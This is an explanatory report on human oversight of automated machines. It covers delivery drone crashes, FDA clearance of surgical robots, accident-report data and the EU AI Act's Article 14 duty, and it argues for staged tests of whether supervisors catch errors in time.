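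Bloomberg reported that two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. A software update had made their laser sensors more prone to false readings, and the drones shut off their motors in the air as though they had landed. They fell roughly 60 metres, which takes about three and a half seconds. No supervisor could have saved a drone at that point, but grounding the fleet after the first crash could have kept the second drone out of the air.

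In the other cases, a human would have had less chance to intervene. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone caught a thin overhead internet cable as it climbed from a customer's yard after a delivery in Waco, Texas. It then shut down in a controlled landing that Amazon had designed for such emergencies. A person standing in the yard might have seen the cable, though it would have been easy to miss against the sky, and a remote supervisor would have needed a very good camera to see it. In February 2026, another of the company's drones hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas.

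Amazon's drone accidents suggest that a person is most useful for stopping further flights, though a few accidents do not show how safe the drones are. In Tolleson and Pendleton, manual control would have made little difference, and the command that mattered was to stop sending drones. Under Part 108, a flight coordinator could give that order without a pilot's certificate, provided the company lets its staff ground the whole fleet after one unexplained loss.

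## Surgical robots under a surgeon's control

A surgeon using a robot is usually much better placed to prevent harm than someone supervising delivery drones from an office. With the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, she sits at a console while the instruments inside the patient copy her hand movements, and they should stop when her hands stop. The robot makes no decisions of its own, so she does not have to catch bad ones.

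A few other robots cut bone or tissue by themselves while the surgeon watches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has let nearly all of them onto the market by the same route as the da Vinci. That route involves a lighter review than a high-risk device gets.

### The three routes to the US market

A maker's route depends on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale. (EU law handles surgical AI separately.)

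| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market, called the predicate | The device is substantially equivalent to the predicate, usually through laboratory tests |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | The risks are low enough, and well enough understood, for the FDA to control them with rules for that type of device |
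| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device is itself safe and effective, normally on the evidence of clinical trials |

The FDA puts all surgical robots in Class II, which means moderate risk. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, trace this to 1993, when the agency cleared the first one, AESOP, which positioned the surgeon's camera.

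A device can be substantially equivalent to its predicate without being identical. It must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. A device that is cleared this way or comes through De Novo can then serve as the predicate for a later device.

Reviewing each new robot by comparing it with an earlier one allows what researchers call "predicate creep". Each robot differs only a little from the one before, but after enough steps the latest has little in common with the first, and no reviewer has had to consider the whole change.

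FDA staff examine a surgical robot before any hospital can buy it, and they can ask for clinical data. No state or federal official carries out a comparable review of a Level 2 car before it goes on sale in California.

### How the surgeon's control helps a robot qualify

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots". According to Lee and colleagues, the agency wanted to stress that the robots it had cleared have no autonomy, because the surgeon must directly and continuously control the instruments. On this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the operation.

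Describing a robot as under a surgeon's control matters in a 510(k) review because reviewers compare its intended use with that of an older device. If both robots are tools that a qualified surgeon controls, the maker can argue that the new one does the same job in a slightly different way. A robot that chose for itself where to cut would raise an obvious new safety question, and its maker might need a different type of review.

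A maker also has to deal with electrical safety, sterility, accuracy and so on, and no surgeon can compensate for a badly sterilised instrument.

"Control" now covers quite different jobs. With the da Vinci, the surgeon moves the instrument. With the more automated robots, Lee and colleagues explain, she reviews the machine's proposed action and decides whether it should go ahead. She is responsible in both cases, but in the second she isn't continuously controlling the robot while it cuts.

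### The 49 robots in the 2024 review

Lee and colleagues studied how autonomous the cleared robots were. They searched the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo databases for decisions since 2015, along with a national database of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, and the team grouped the relevant ones into 49 robots. Fifteen of these had first reached the market before 2015 and gained new clearances during the period.

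The team then gave each robot a level. At Level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. At Level 2, the robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and at Level 3 it can also generate a strategy for the individual patient. The team placed none of the robots at Level 4 or 5.

The table combines the review's counts with its list of the more automated robots:

| Level | Robots | 510(k) | De Novo | With clinical test data |
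| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, robot assistance | 42 (86%) | 38 | 4 | 13 (31%) |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 (8%) | 3 | 1 | 3 (75%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 (6%) | 3 | 0 | 3 (100%) |

The FDA cleared the three most autonomous robots through 510(k). One mills bone for knee and hip replacements, one plans and aims prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Four of the five robots that took the De Novo route were at Level 1, where the surgeon does everything. Robots took that route because they had no predicate, and even a robot with little autonomy can lack one.

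The last column is more reassuring, because every Level 3 robot had clinical test data, compared with fewer than a third of those at Level 1. There were only three Level 3 robots, so this could be chance, but it suggests that the more automated robots were not authorized on laboratory tests alone. The review does not assess how good the clinical studies were or whether they tested the surgeon's ability to stop a mistake.

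The levels also depend on judgement. Lee and colleagues put autonomous bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, puts it at Level 4 on a similar scale because the robot removes the bone itself under supervision.

Makers sometimes describe their products differently to the FDA and to customers. They mentioned machine learning in the FDA documents for two of the 49 robots. For three more, they mentioned it on their websites but not in the FDA summaries. Lee and colleagues did not establish why. The companies may have added the features later, or their marketing departments may have used the term loosely.

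### What the surgeon does while the machine cuts

The bone-milling robot is the TSolution One, made by Think Surgical. Its planning software designs a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon checks the plan. Before the robot cuts, she must register the anatomy by matching the bone on the operating table to the bone in the plan. The robot then prepares the bone automatically while she watches the monitor and the cutting tool. She has a control for stopping the robot.

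The AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon views the prostate through a camera in the urethra and by ultrasound, and uses the images to map the tissue to remove. The robot then steers the jet to follow the map. This was the Level 2 robot that the FDA authorized through De Novo, which let the agency write rules for the new type of device. One rule requires the maker to teach doctors how to override or stop the cutting.

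While either machine is cutting, the surgeon has much the same job, which is to watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One a level higher because its software produces the plan, whereas the surgeon does more of the planning with the AquaBeam. A robot's level is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to supervise.

Supervising these robots should be easier than supervising a Level 2 car. The surgeon has approved the plan, so she knows what the robot is about to do and when the dangerous part begins, while a driver has to guess what the car will do. The patient is lying still, other staff are also watching, and stopping is nearly always safe, which it isn't on a motorway.

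Stopping in time can still be difficult. Suppose a cutter moves off course at 5 mm per second. A surgeon who stops it within one second limits the error to 5 mm. If she took 2.72 seconds, the average for drivers in the pooled take-over experiments, the cutter would travel nearly 14 mm. A surgeon with a finger on the button is probably faster than those drivers, but a few millimetres can matter near a nerve or ligament.

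A stop control is also useless if the surgeon doesn't notice the mistake. If the registration is 3 mm out, the robot will cut in the wrong place while following its plan exactly. The monitor may show nothing unusual, so the surgeon would have to detect the error from the bone itself. Her most valuable checks are therefore probably those she makes before cutting starts, when she has time to measure again. A review that relies on her supervision should test those checks at least as carefully as the stop button.

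### The software that escapes review altogether

American law has a complete exemption based on human review, but it applies to software that advises clinicians. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so hospitals can use it without FDA review.

The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors such as a heart monitor.
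2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software in deciding about a patient.

A program that lists suitable drugs for an asthma patient and shows the guidelines it used can meet all four. The doctor can read the guidelines and disagree.

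FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the criteria. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The FDA normally treats software that gives a single specific instruction as a device, but it now intends not to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the changes are not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

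A surgical robot fails these criteria, most obviously because it acts on the patient's body instead of giving advice. Its planning software would usually fail them too, even if it were assessed separately from the robot. The FDA lists software that turns scans into three-dimensional models for planning orthopaedic surgery as a device, because it analyses images and provides a specific treatment directive. Software that plans radiation treatment from scans is also a device, even though a clinician reviews the plan.

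The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review software's advice on an urgent decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may therefore fall outside regulation, while a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours still counts as a medical device.

The guidance also discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them. The FDA notes that the bias gets worse under time pressure.

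That is a sensible test of whether human review can replace official review, and it is stricter than anything California applies to a Level 2 car. A driver cannot inspect the basis for the car's next steering movement and has perhaps two seconds to disagree with it. In a robot operation, a surgeon can study a bone-milling plan for as long as she likes, so reviewing the plan would pass the time test, but watching the cutter would not.

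### What the accident reports reveal about intervention

The best evidence on how robotic operations go wrong is fairly old. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. They wrote software to extract details from the free-text descriptions and checked the results by hand. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still describes their data as the most comprehensive available.

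Researchers found 10,624 reports of problems, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over a period when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. From 2007, injuries and deaths together stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations.

In 780 cases, the surgical team gave up on the robot and finished by another method, such as open surgery or ordinary keyhole surgery. This is called conversion, and it is the nearest thing in surgery to a driver taking over. How often it followed a malfunction varied greatly:

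| Malfunction | Reports | With injury or death | With conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System error detected by the robot | 536 | 24 (4%) | 330 (62%) |
| Video lost or blurred | 275 | 18 (7%) | 145 (53%) |
| Instrument moved without a command, or did not work | 1,078 | 54 (5%) | 93 (9%) |
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 120 (8%) | 38 (2%) |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 (17%) | 18 (2%) |

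When the robot detected its own fault or the video image failed, the surgeon could hardly miss the problem, and the team usually switched to operating without the robot. Few of these reports mention an injury. This is consistent with the driving experiments, in which people did much better when the car alerted them to take over.

Arcing is different because a spark can burn tissue before anyone can react, perhaps outside the camera's view. It had the highest share of injuries in the table, even though the surgeon was controlling the instruments herself. Better insulation would help, but more attentive supervision probably would not.

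The third row does not show that surgeons caught 95% of unwanted movements. The category includes instruments that failed to work, which surgeons do not need to catch. The reports also do not reliably record whether the surgeon stopped a movement, it stopped by itself, or it happened to touch nothing important.

### Why the reports cannot give an intervention rate

The FDA's database contains reports of problems but no count of operations, so Alemzadeh and colleagues took that number from Intuitive's annual reports and investor presentations, in some years by measuring the bars on a graph. The company had a reason to make its sales look good, so the true number of operations may be lower and the accident rates higher.

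Missing reports are a bigger problem. The 780 conversions work out at about one in 2,200 operations. Hospitals that published their own records reported conversions because of robot failures in 0.9% of operations on average, or one in 110, which is 20 times the rate. These hospitals may not be typical, but the gap is too large to treat the FDA's figures as more than a minimum.

Reporting habits also change. Reports rose sharply around 2013, after Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the press began to question the safety of robotic surgery. Manufacturers and distributors submitted 98% of all reports, and they are more likely to hear about a broken part than about a surgeon's mistake.

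The reports seldom show whether the surgeon could have prevented the harm, which is the question that matters most for oversight. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports from before 2013. The reporters attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. Twenty-seven reports gave no usable cause. Most of the patients died after the operation, by which time nobody could say much about the timing of decisions at the console.

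One injury report gives a fuller picture. An electronic part failed and the robot went into an error state from which it could not recover. The surgeon carried on with someone operating the camera by hand instead of converting to non-robotic surgery. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the patient's abdomen or chest inflated leaked away, and the patient was injured. The surgeon knew about the fault in plenty of time, but the decision to persist was doubtful, and poor training for such emergencies seems to have contributed.

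A surgeon who has planned a robotic operation has reasons to continue with it even when converting to open surgery would be safer, including that converting may mean a larger wound. Driving experiments rarely test this kind of supervision failure. Hospitals can reduce the pressure to continue by agreeing beforehand when to convert and by practising the conversion.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from robots that surgeons control by hand. It suggests that direct control is workable, but it provides very little information about how well surgeons supervise a robot that cuts on its own.

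In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, describing 546 events, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. They recorded which events led to injury, delay or conversion to the manual technique, but reports alone cannot show how often any of these happens per operation.

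### Recent reports on AI-assisted surgery

A more worrying case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head but does not itself move. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it.

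According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, most of them allegedly after the system gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both have sued. A lawyer for one told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

None of this proves that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody has confirmed the reports, and the system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says they show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Part of the roughly ninefold rise in yearly reports may come from more operations or from the publicity around the lawsuits, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without the number of operations before and after 2021.

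If the allegations are true, though, they show a weakness in relying on the surgeon's control, because a supervisor needs some evidence from outside the machine to catch its errors. The surgeon held the instrument and could have stopped at any moment, but he had no reason to, since the machine was also his source of information about whether he was in the right place.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and many of the devices have nothing to do with surgery, so the total does not measure harm from surgical AI.

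Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorisation. Tuoi Tre News reports that this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found beforehand. Most AI devices reach the market without tests on patients, because their makers can cite older devices, including ones with no AI.

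The FDA may also be less able to review devices closely than it was. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The government says it applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Research robots can do considerably more than the ones on sale. In July 2025, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University published in *Science Robotics* an experiment with a robot called SRT-H, which had learned from human demonstrations. One part of its software planned each step in words and could issue a correction if a movement went wrong. Another part moved the instruments.

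Researchers tested a surgical robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. The robot did the stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. It completed this stage on all eight, correcting its own mistakes several times, and nobody had to step in.

The eight successes are impressive, but they don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight operations without a failure. Tissue from a dead animal also doesn't bleed, and bleeding is what makes a slip near an artery so dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of the field, reports a lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

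The self-corrections would make such a robot awkward to supervise. A surgeon who sees it miss its grip has to judge whether it is about to fix the mistake or make it worse. If she stops it every time, she might as well operate herself. If she learns that it usually recovers, she may wait too long, like the drivers on the test track who expected the car to brake. SRT-H also selects each movement as it goes, so she has no approved plan to compare its work with, as she does with the TSolution One.

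### Whether autonomy should determine the review

There is a good case for the present system. Surgeons are trained professionals who choose when to use the robot and can usually stop it safely. The accident reports show no sign that the 510(k) route has produced a disaster, and the three most autonomous robots had clinical data anyway. Lee and colleagues also warn that premarket approval takes far more time and money, which could keep small companies out and leave the smaller surgical specialties with fewer robots.

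A technology can go through premarket approval and still become widely used. The excimer lasers that reshape the cornea went through it in the 1990s, and laser eye surgery became routine. *Surgery 4.0* cites laser eye surgery as an example of highly autonomous surgery.

Lee and colleagues argue that the rules should recognise levels of autonomy. The FDA could use these levels to decide which devices count as substantially equivalent, so that a robot that plans and cuts by itself could not rely on comparison with one that a surgeon controls. The most autonomous robots might need premarket approval, as others had already suggested. It is also unclear who should judge a machine that makes medical decisions, because the FDA regulates devices and largely leaves the practice of medicine to others.

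A surgeon's direct control is a safety feature, and a manufacturer that removes it should have to show what replaces it. Laboratory tests of equivalence to an older robot seem unlikely to show this if the older robot never acted alone.

Basing the whole review on a device's autonomy level would work less well. The TruDi would be at the bottom of any such scale because it moves nothing, yet the alleged injuries are as serious as any a robot might cause. The AquaBeam and the TSolution One are at different levels but leave the surgeon with a similar job during the cutting. Researchers disagree on whether bone milling is Level 3 or Level 4, and if the stricter route began at Level 4, companies would have a strong reason to prefer Level 3. Lee and colleagues accept that levels do not capture all of the risk, which depends on the procedure.

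It would be more useful for the FDA to ask which errors the surgeon is supposed to catch, how she would notice them and how long she would have to respond. Makers could test this without risk to patients by registering a plastic bone 3 mm out of place, or making the navigation screen show the wrong position, and counting how many surgeons notice before the cut. The FDA already suggests that developers of decision-support software may need usability tests to show that clinicians can really review the software's advice, and the case for such tests is at least as strong for a robot that cuts bone.

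## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and the machines it does not directly reach

The EU's AI Act comes closer than American device law to addressing what a surgeon needs to catch a robot's mistakes. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as "high-risk". Under Article 14, the maker of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Many surgical robots with AI will be high-risk, but the duty does not apply to them until August 2028. For cars and drones, the legislators left the matter almost entirely to existing safety laws.

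Under the Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk however closely people supervise it, whereas California's permit rule excludes a car because somebody has to watch it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that human involvement does not affect the classification because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. The guidelines are not binding, but this point seems to follow from the Act, which makes oversight one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

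### What the supervisor must be able to do

Under the general duty in Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14(3) lets the maker build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

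The fourth paragraph lists what the maker must enable the supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies each item to a surgeon watching a robot cut bone:

| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Know how far the robot's map of the bone can be out |
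| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system (automation bias) | Remember that a normal-looking screen can be wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understand the cutting plan and any warnings |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the plan and operate by hand |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Press a button that halts the cutter without further damage |

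*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how contracts could support human oversight, argues that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but not to be present. This reading resembles the EU's drone rule, under which a flight is not autonomous if the pilot could intervene. But clause (a) also covers monitoring, so a stop button would hardly be enough if nobody were monitoring the system.

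The clause on automation bias is the weakest because it concerns whether supervisors are aware of the problem, and awareness may do little to solve it. Many drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed despite the researchers' warnings. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes such a failure as one the clause "anticipates and cannot prevent".

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates two human roles that lawyers often confuse. In the first, the system cannot produce a decision without the person. In the second, which is the subject of Article 14, the system runs by itself and the person can step in. On this view, a surgeon moving the da Vinci's instruments is operating, while a surgeon watching a robot mill bone is overseeing. The paper adds that a person who rubber-stamps the machine's output provides no meaningful oversight, even though they approve every decision.

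Article 26 also requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a surgical robot, the deployer would usually be the hospital. Authority matters because a surgeon who expects trouble from her managers for abandoning a robotic operation may continue it for too long.

In July 2026 an EU law known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act and softened the general duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that the stricter duty in Article 26 remains. That duty would not help with privately owned cars even if the Act applied to them directly, because someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

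### Whether anyone must prove that supervisors intervene in time

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum intervention rate or maximum response time, and they do not expressly require the maker to test the system with the kind of people who will supervise it. A robot with a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button could arguably meet every requirement in the table even if surgeons usually pressed the button too late.

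The Act can also be read more strictly. Article 9, on risk management, requires the maker to test a high-risk system before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to make sure it meets the Act's requirements. Effective oversight is one of those requirements, so an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that the oversight works.

However, the maker chooses what to measure. It could test how quickly the cutter stops after somebody presses the button, an engineering question with a reassuring answer, and not how long a surgeon takes to realise she should press it. An assessor can object, but Article 14 does not specify which test is right.

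### Why Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and drones

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. High-risk AI in a product under Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, the legislators left nearly everything to the product's own law. The position after the Omnibus is as follows:

| Machine | Section of Annex I | How Article 14 affects it | Deadline |
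| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | B | The Commission must take it into account when making new vehicle rules | None |
| Civil drone | B | The Commission must take it into account when making new aviation rules | None |
| Industrial machinery | B, since July 2026 | The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | A, as a medical device | It applies directly if the robot's AI is high-risk | 2 August 2028 |

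The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the official text of the amendments. The new Article 2(2) applies only some provisions to Section B products, mainly the classification rule, a new article on testing and the articles that amend other laws. Article 14 is not included, so a supervised car can contain a high-risk AI system without its maker having any direct duty under that article.

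The duty to take the Act's requirements into account when making new rules has applied only since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also extended it to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. "Take into account" is a weak phrase, because the Commission could consider a requirement and decide it does not suit aircraft.

In July 2026, the legislators wrote in the recitals of the Omnibus that vehicle and aviation laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course". The main rules on supervision in these fields, UN Regulation 171 for cars and Regulation 2019/947 for drones, date from before the duty applied. For now, a Dutch driver supervising a Tesla has to rely on vehicle law for protection. It is also unclear how much the duty would influence later versions of Regulation 171, because negotiators at the United Nations draft it and the Commission is only one participant.

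The new article on testing, Article 60a, may prove more useful. Under it, member states can let companies test Section B products in real conditions to check whether they meet Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include the oversight duty. The company and the authority must agree on a test plan. An authority could use the plan to demand the recordings needed to estimate how often drivers correct the car in time, but the article does not require anyone to collect them.

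### When a surgical robot is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. EU law lets makers assess many of the lowest-risk medical devices themselves, but a surgical robot will normally need a notified body.

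The Omnibus narrowed the first condition so that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts as one, whatever the maker calls it. Software that guides a cutter would clearly qualify, and navigation software like the TruDi's should too, even though it moves nothing. Software that files videos of operations probably would not qualify.

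The notified body must check a high-risk robot against the Act's requirements, including Article 14, as part of its ordinary device assessment. In that respect, European law is more demanding than the American 510(k) route.

The Commission may, however, limit the oversight duty in Article 14. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where medical-device law and other Section A laws already protect people at least as well as a requirement of the Act, so that the requirement can apply less fully. The overall level of protection must not fall, but for oversight this is hard to judge unless someone has measured how well supervisors perform under either law.

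### What the change for machinery leaves unclear

Until July 2026, the EU's Machinery Regulation was in Section A, so makers of high-risk AI in industrial machines faced two sets of requirements. The Omnibus moved it to Section B to reduce the overlap. The Commission must still add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This obligation is much firmer than the one for cars and drones.

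The Machinery Regulation already addresses some of the same concerns. Mahler (2024) found in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the regulation treats supervision as crucial when people use autonomous robots and limits what a self-learning machine may do. He also noted that a medical robot could fall under machinery law, medical-device law and the AI Act at once.

The change therefore created a problem for surgical robots, which are both machines and medical devices. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, written before the final text, suggests that AI for moving the arm, avoiding collisions or limiting force might belong to the machinery side, while AI for recognising tissue, navigating or recommending treatment would more probably belong to the medical side. The law firm thinks a blanket exemption for surgical robots is unlikely and expects that makers may have to classify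 each function separately.

The final text has a rule for systems covered by both Section A of Annex I and Annex III, the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, but none for products covered by both sections of Annex I. A maker could argue that Article 2(2) removes the Act's requirements from AI "related to products covered by" the laws in Section B, which now include machinery law. But the legislators moved machinery to Section B and deliberately left medical devices in Section A, so they can hardly have meant to exempt every medical device with a motor.

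Assessing a robot's functions separately would also make little sense for oversight. Suppose a robot's software misclassifies a ligament as bone and its force limiter fails to stop the cutter. The surgeon has to catch the combined error, and the time she has to do so depends on both parts. If different bodies assessed the two parts under different laws, perhaps neither would examine her whole task.

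### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

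Robot models already on the market may remain exempt for much longer. If a maker sells the first robot of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with a new robot nearly ready in early 2028 will therefore have a good reason to start selling it before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could matter for public hospitals.

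### The exemption in Article 6(3)

An AI system is not exempt from the high-risk rules merely because a human makes the final decision. People sometimes assume otherwise, probably because of Article 6(3), which exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. A program that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify, as might one that checks a completed human assessment for inconsistencies, provided that a person properly reviews the result.

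This exemption applies only to the uses in Annex III. Cars, drones and surgical robots become high-risk through Article 6(1), so their makers cannot use the exemption, whatever the supervisor does. Even for Annex III uses, a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption has further conditions and never covers a system that profiles people.

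### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Second, the policies make matters worse, because they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security, and they let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

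Green wanted agencies to produce evidence before they relied on human oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that research supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 is a design rule that accompanies duties on testing, risk management, accuracy and robustness. A maker must still build an accurate system even if a person supervises it. Human involvement does not lower the system's classification either, so the Act gives makers less reason to add a nominal supervisor. The defender can also argue that a dangerous machine should have a stop button even if people sometimes press it late.

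This reply is fairly convincing for surgical robots, where oversight is an extra requirement. It is less convincing for the risks that remain after the maker has done everything else, which human oversight under the Act is particularly meant to address. Those risks probably include the rare and surprising errors that people are worst at catching, as Bainbridge pointed out about industrial plants.

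Green was writing about government decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, but his criticism seems to fit vehicle law better than the AI Act. Regulation 171 rests on the assumption that the driver will make up for the car's failings, and Green wanted evidence for assumptions of this kind. Under his proposal, RDW would have had to show that ordinary owners catch Tesla's mistakes in time, and publish the data for others to examine, before it approved the system.

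### How assessors could test compliance

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from an auditor's checklist based on Article 14 to research that measures whether oversight works in the setting where people will use the system.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives an example checklist for software that helps choose job candidates. Its questions cover who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens, whether the overseers have adequate training, and how they learn about faults. These questions are sensible, and a company should be able to answer them, but it could answer them all well without knowing how often its recruiters notice a bad recommendation.

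*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them. For oversight, the methods include confirming that an organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms, and that users can switch AI functions on and off. These checks are necessary because they establish that a control exists. But most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments had working brakes, so a working control does not guarantee that a person will prevent a crash.

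A test with real supervisors would be more informative and need not be enormous. Suppose a notified body wants to be 95% confident that surgeons catch at least 90% of a certain kind of error. The maker could stage the error on a plastic bone, once for each surgeon. If every surgeon caught it, 29 surgeons would be enough, because a group with a true rate of 90% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through without a miss:

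0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

To show a rate of 99% in the same way, the maker would need 299 surgeons. It could not recruit fewer and test each one ten times, because only the first error would surprise them. It might also have to repeat the whole test after a major software update. Still, a test with 29 surgeons seems a modest requirement for a robot that cuts bone.

The detailed requirements will probably come from a European standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among ten areas for which it has requested standards. DIN, the German standards body, has published a draft of the oversight standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open to public comment until 7 October 2026. If the EU formally adopts the standard, assessors will presume that a maker who follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. A standard that required tests with supervisors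 would therefore largely fill the gap in Article 14. But according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this one is not specific to any sector, so it can hardly state how many seconds a surgeon has to stop a cutter. Experts on surgical robots would have to work that out separately.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the high-risk duties apply, private contracts will determine whether a system's human fallback is genuine, and that much depends on how large a penalty the courts will enforce. A hospital could, for instance, require the maker to pay if surgeons fail a staged test, which would give the maker a financial reason to care about the intervention rate. But the hospital would have to think of asking for the test, and the patient, who has the most to lose, would have no say in the contract.
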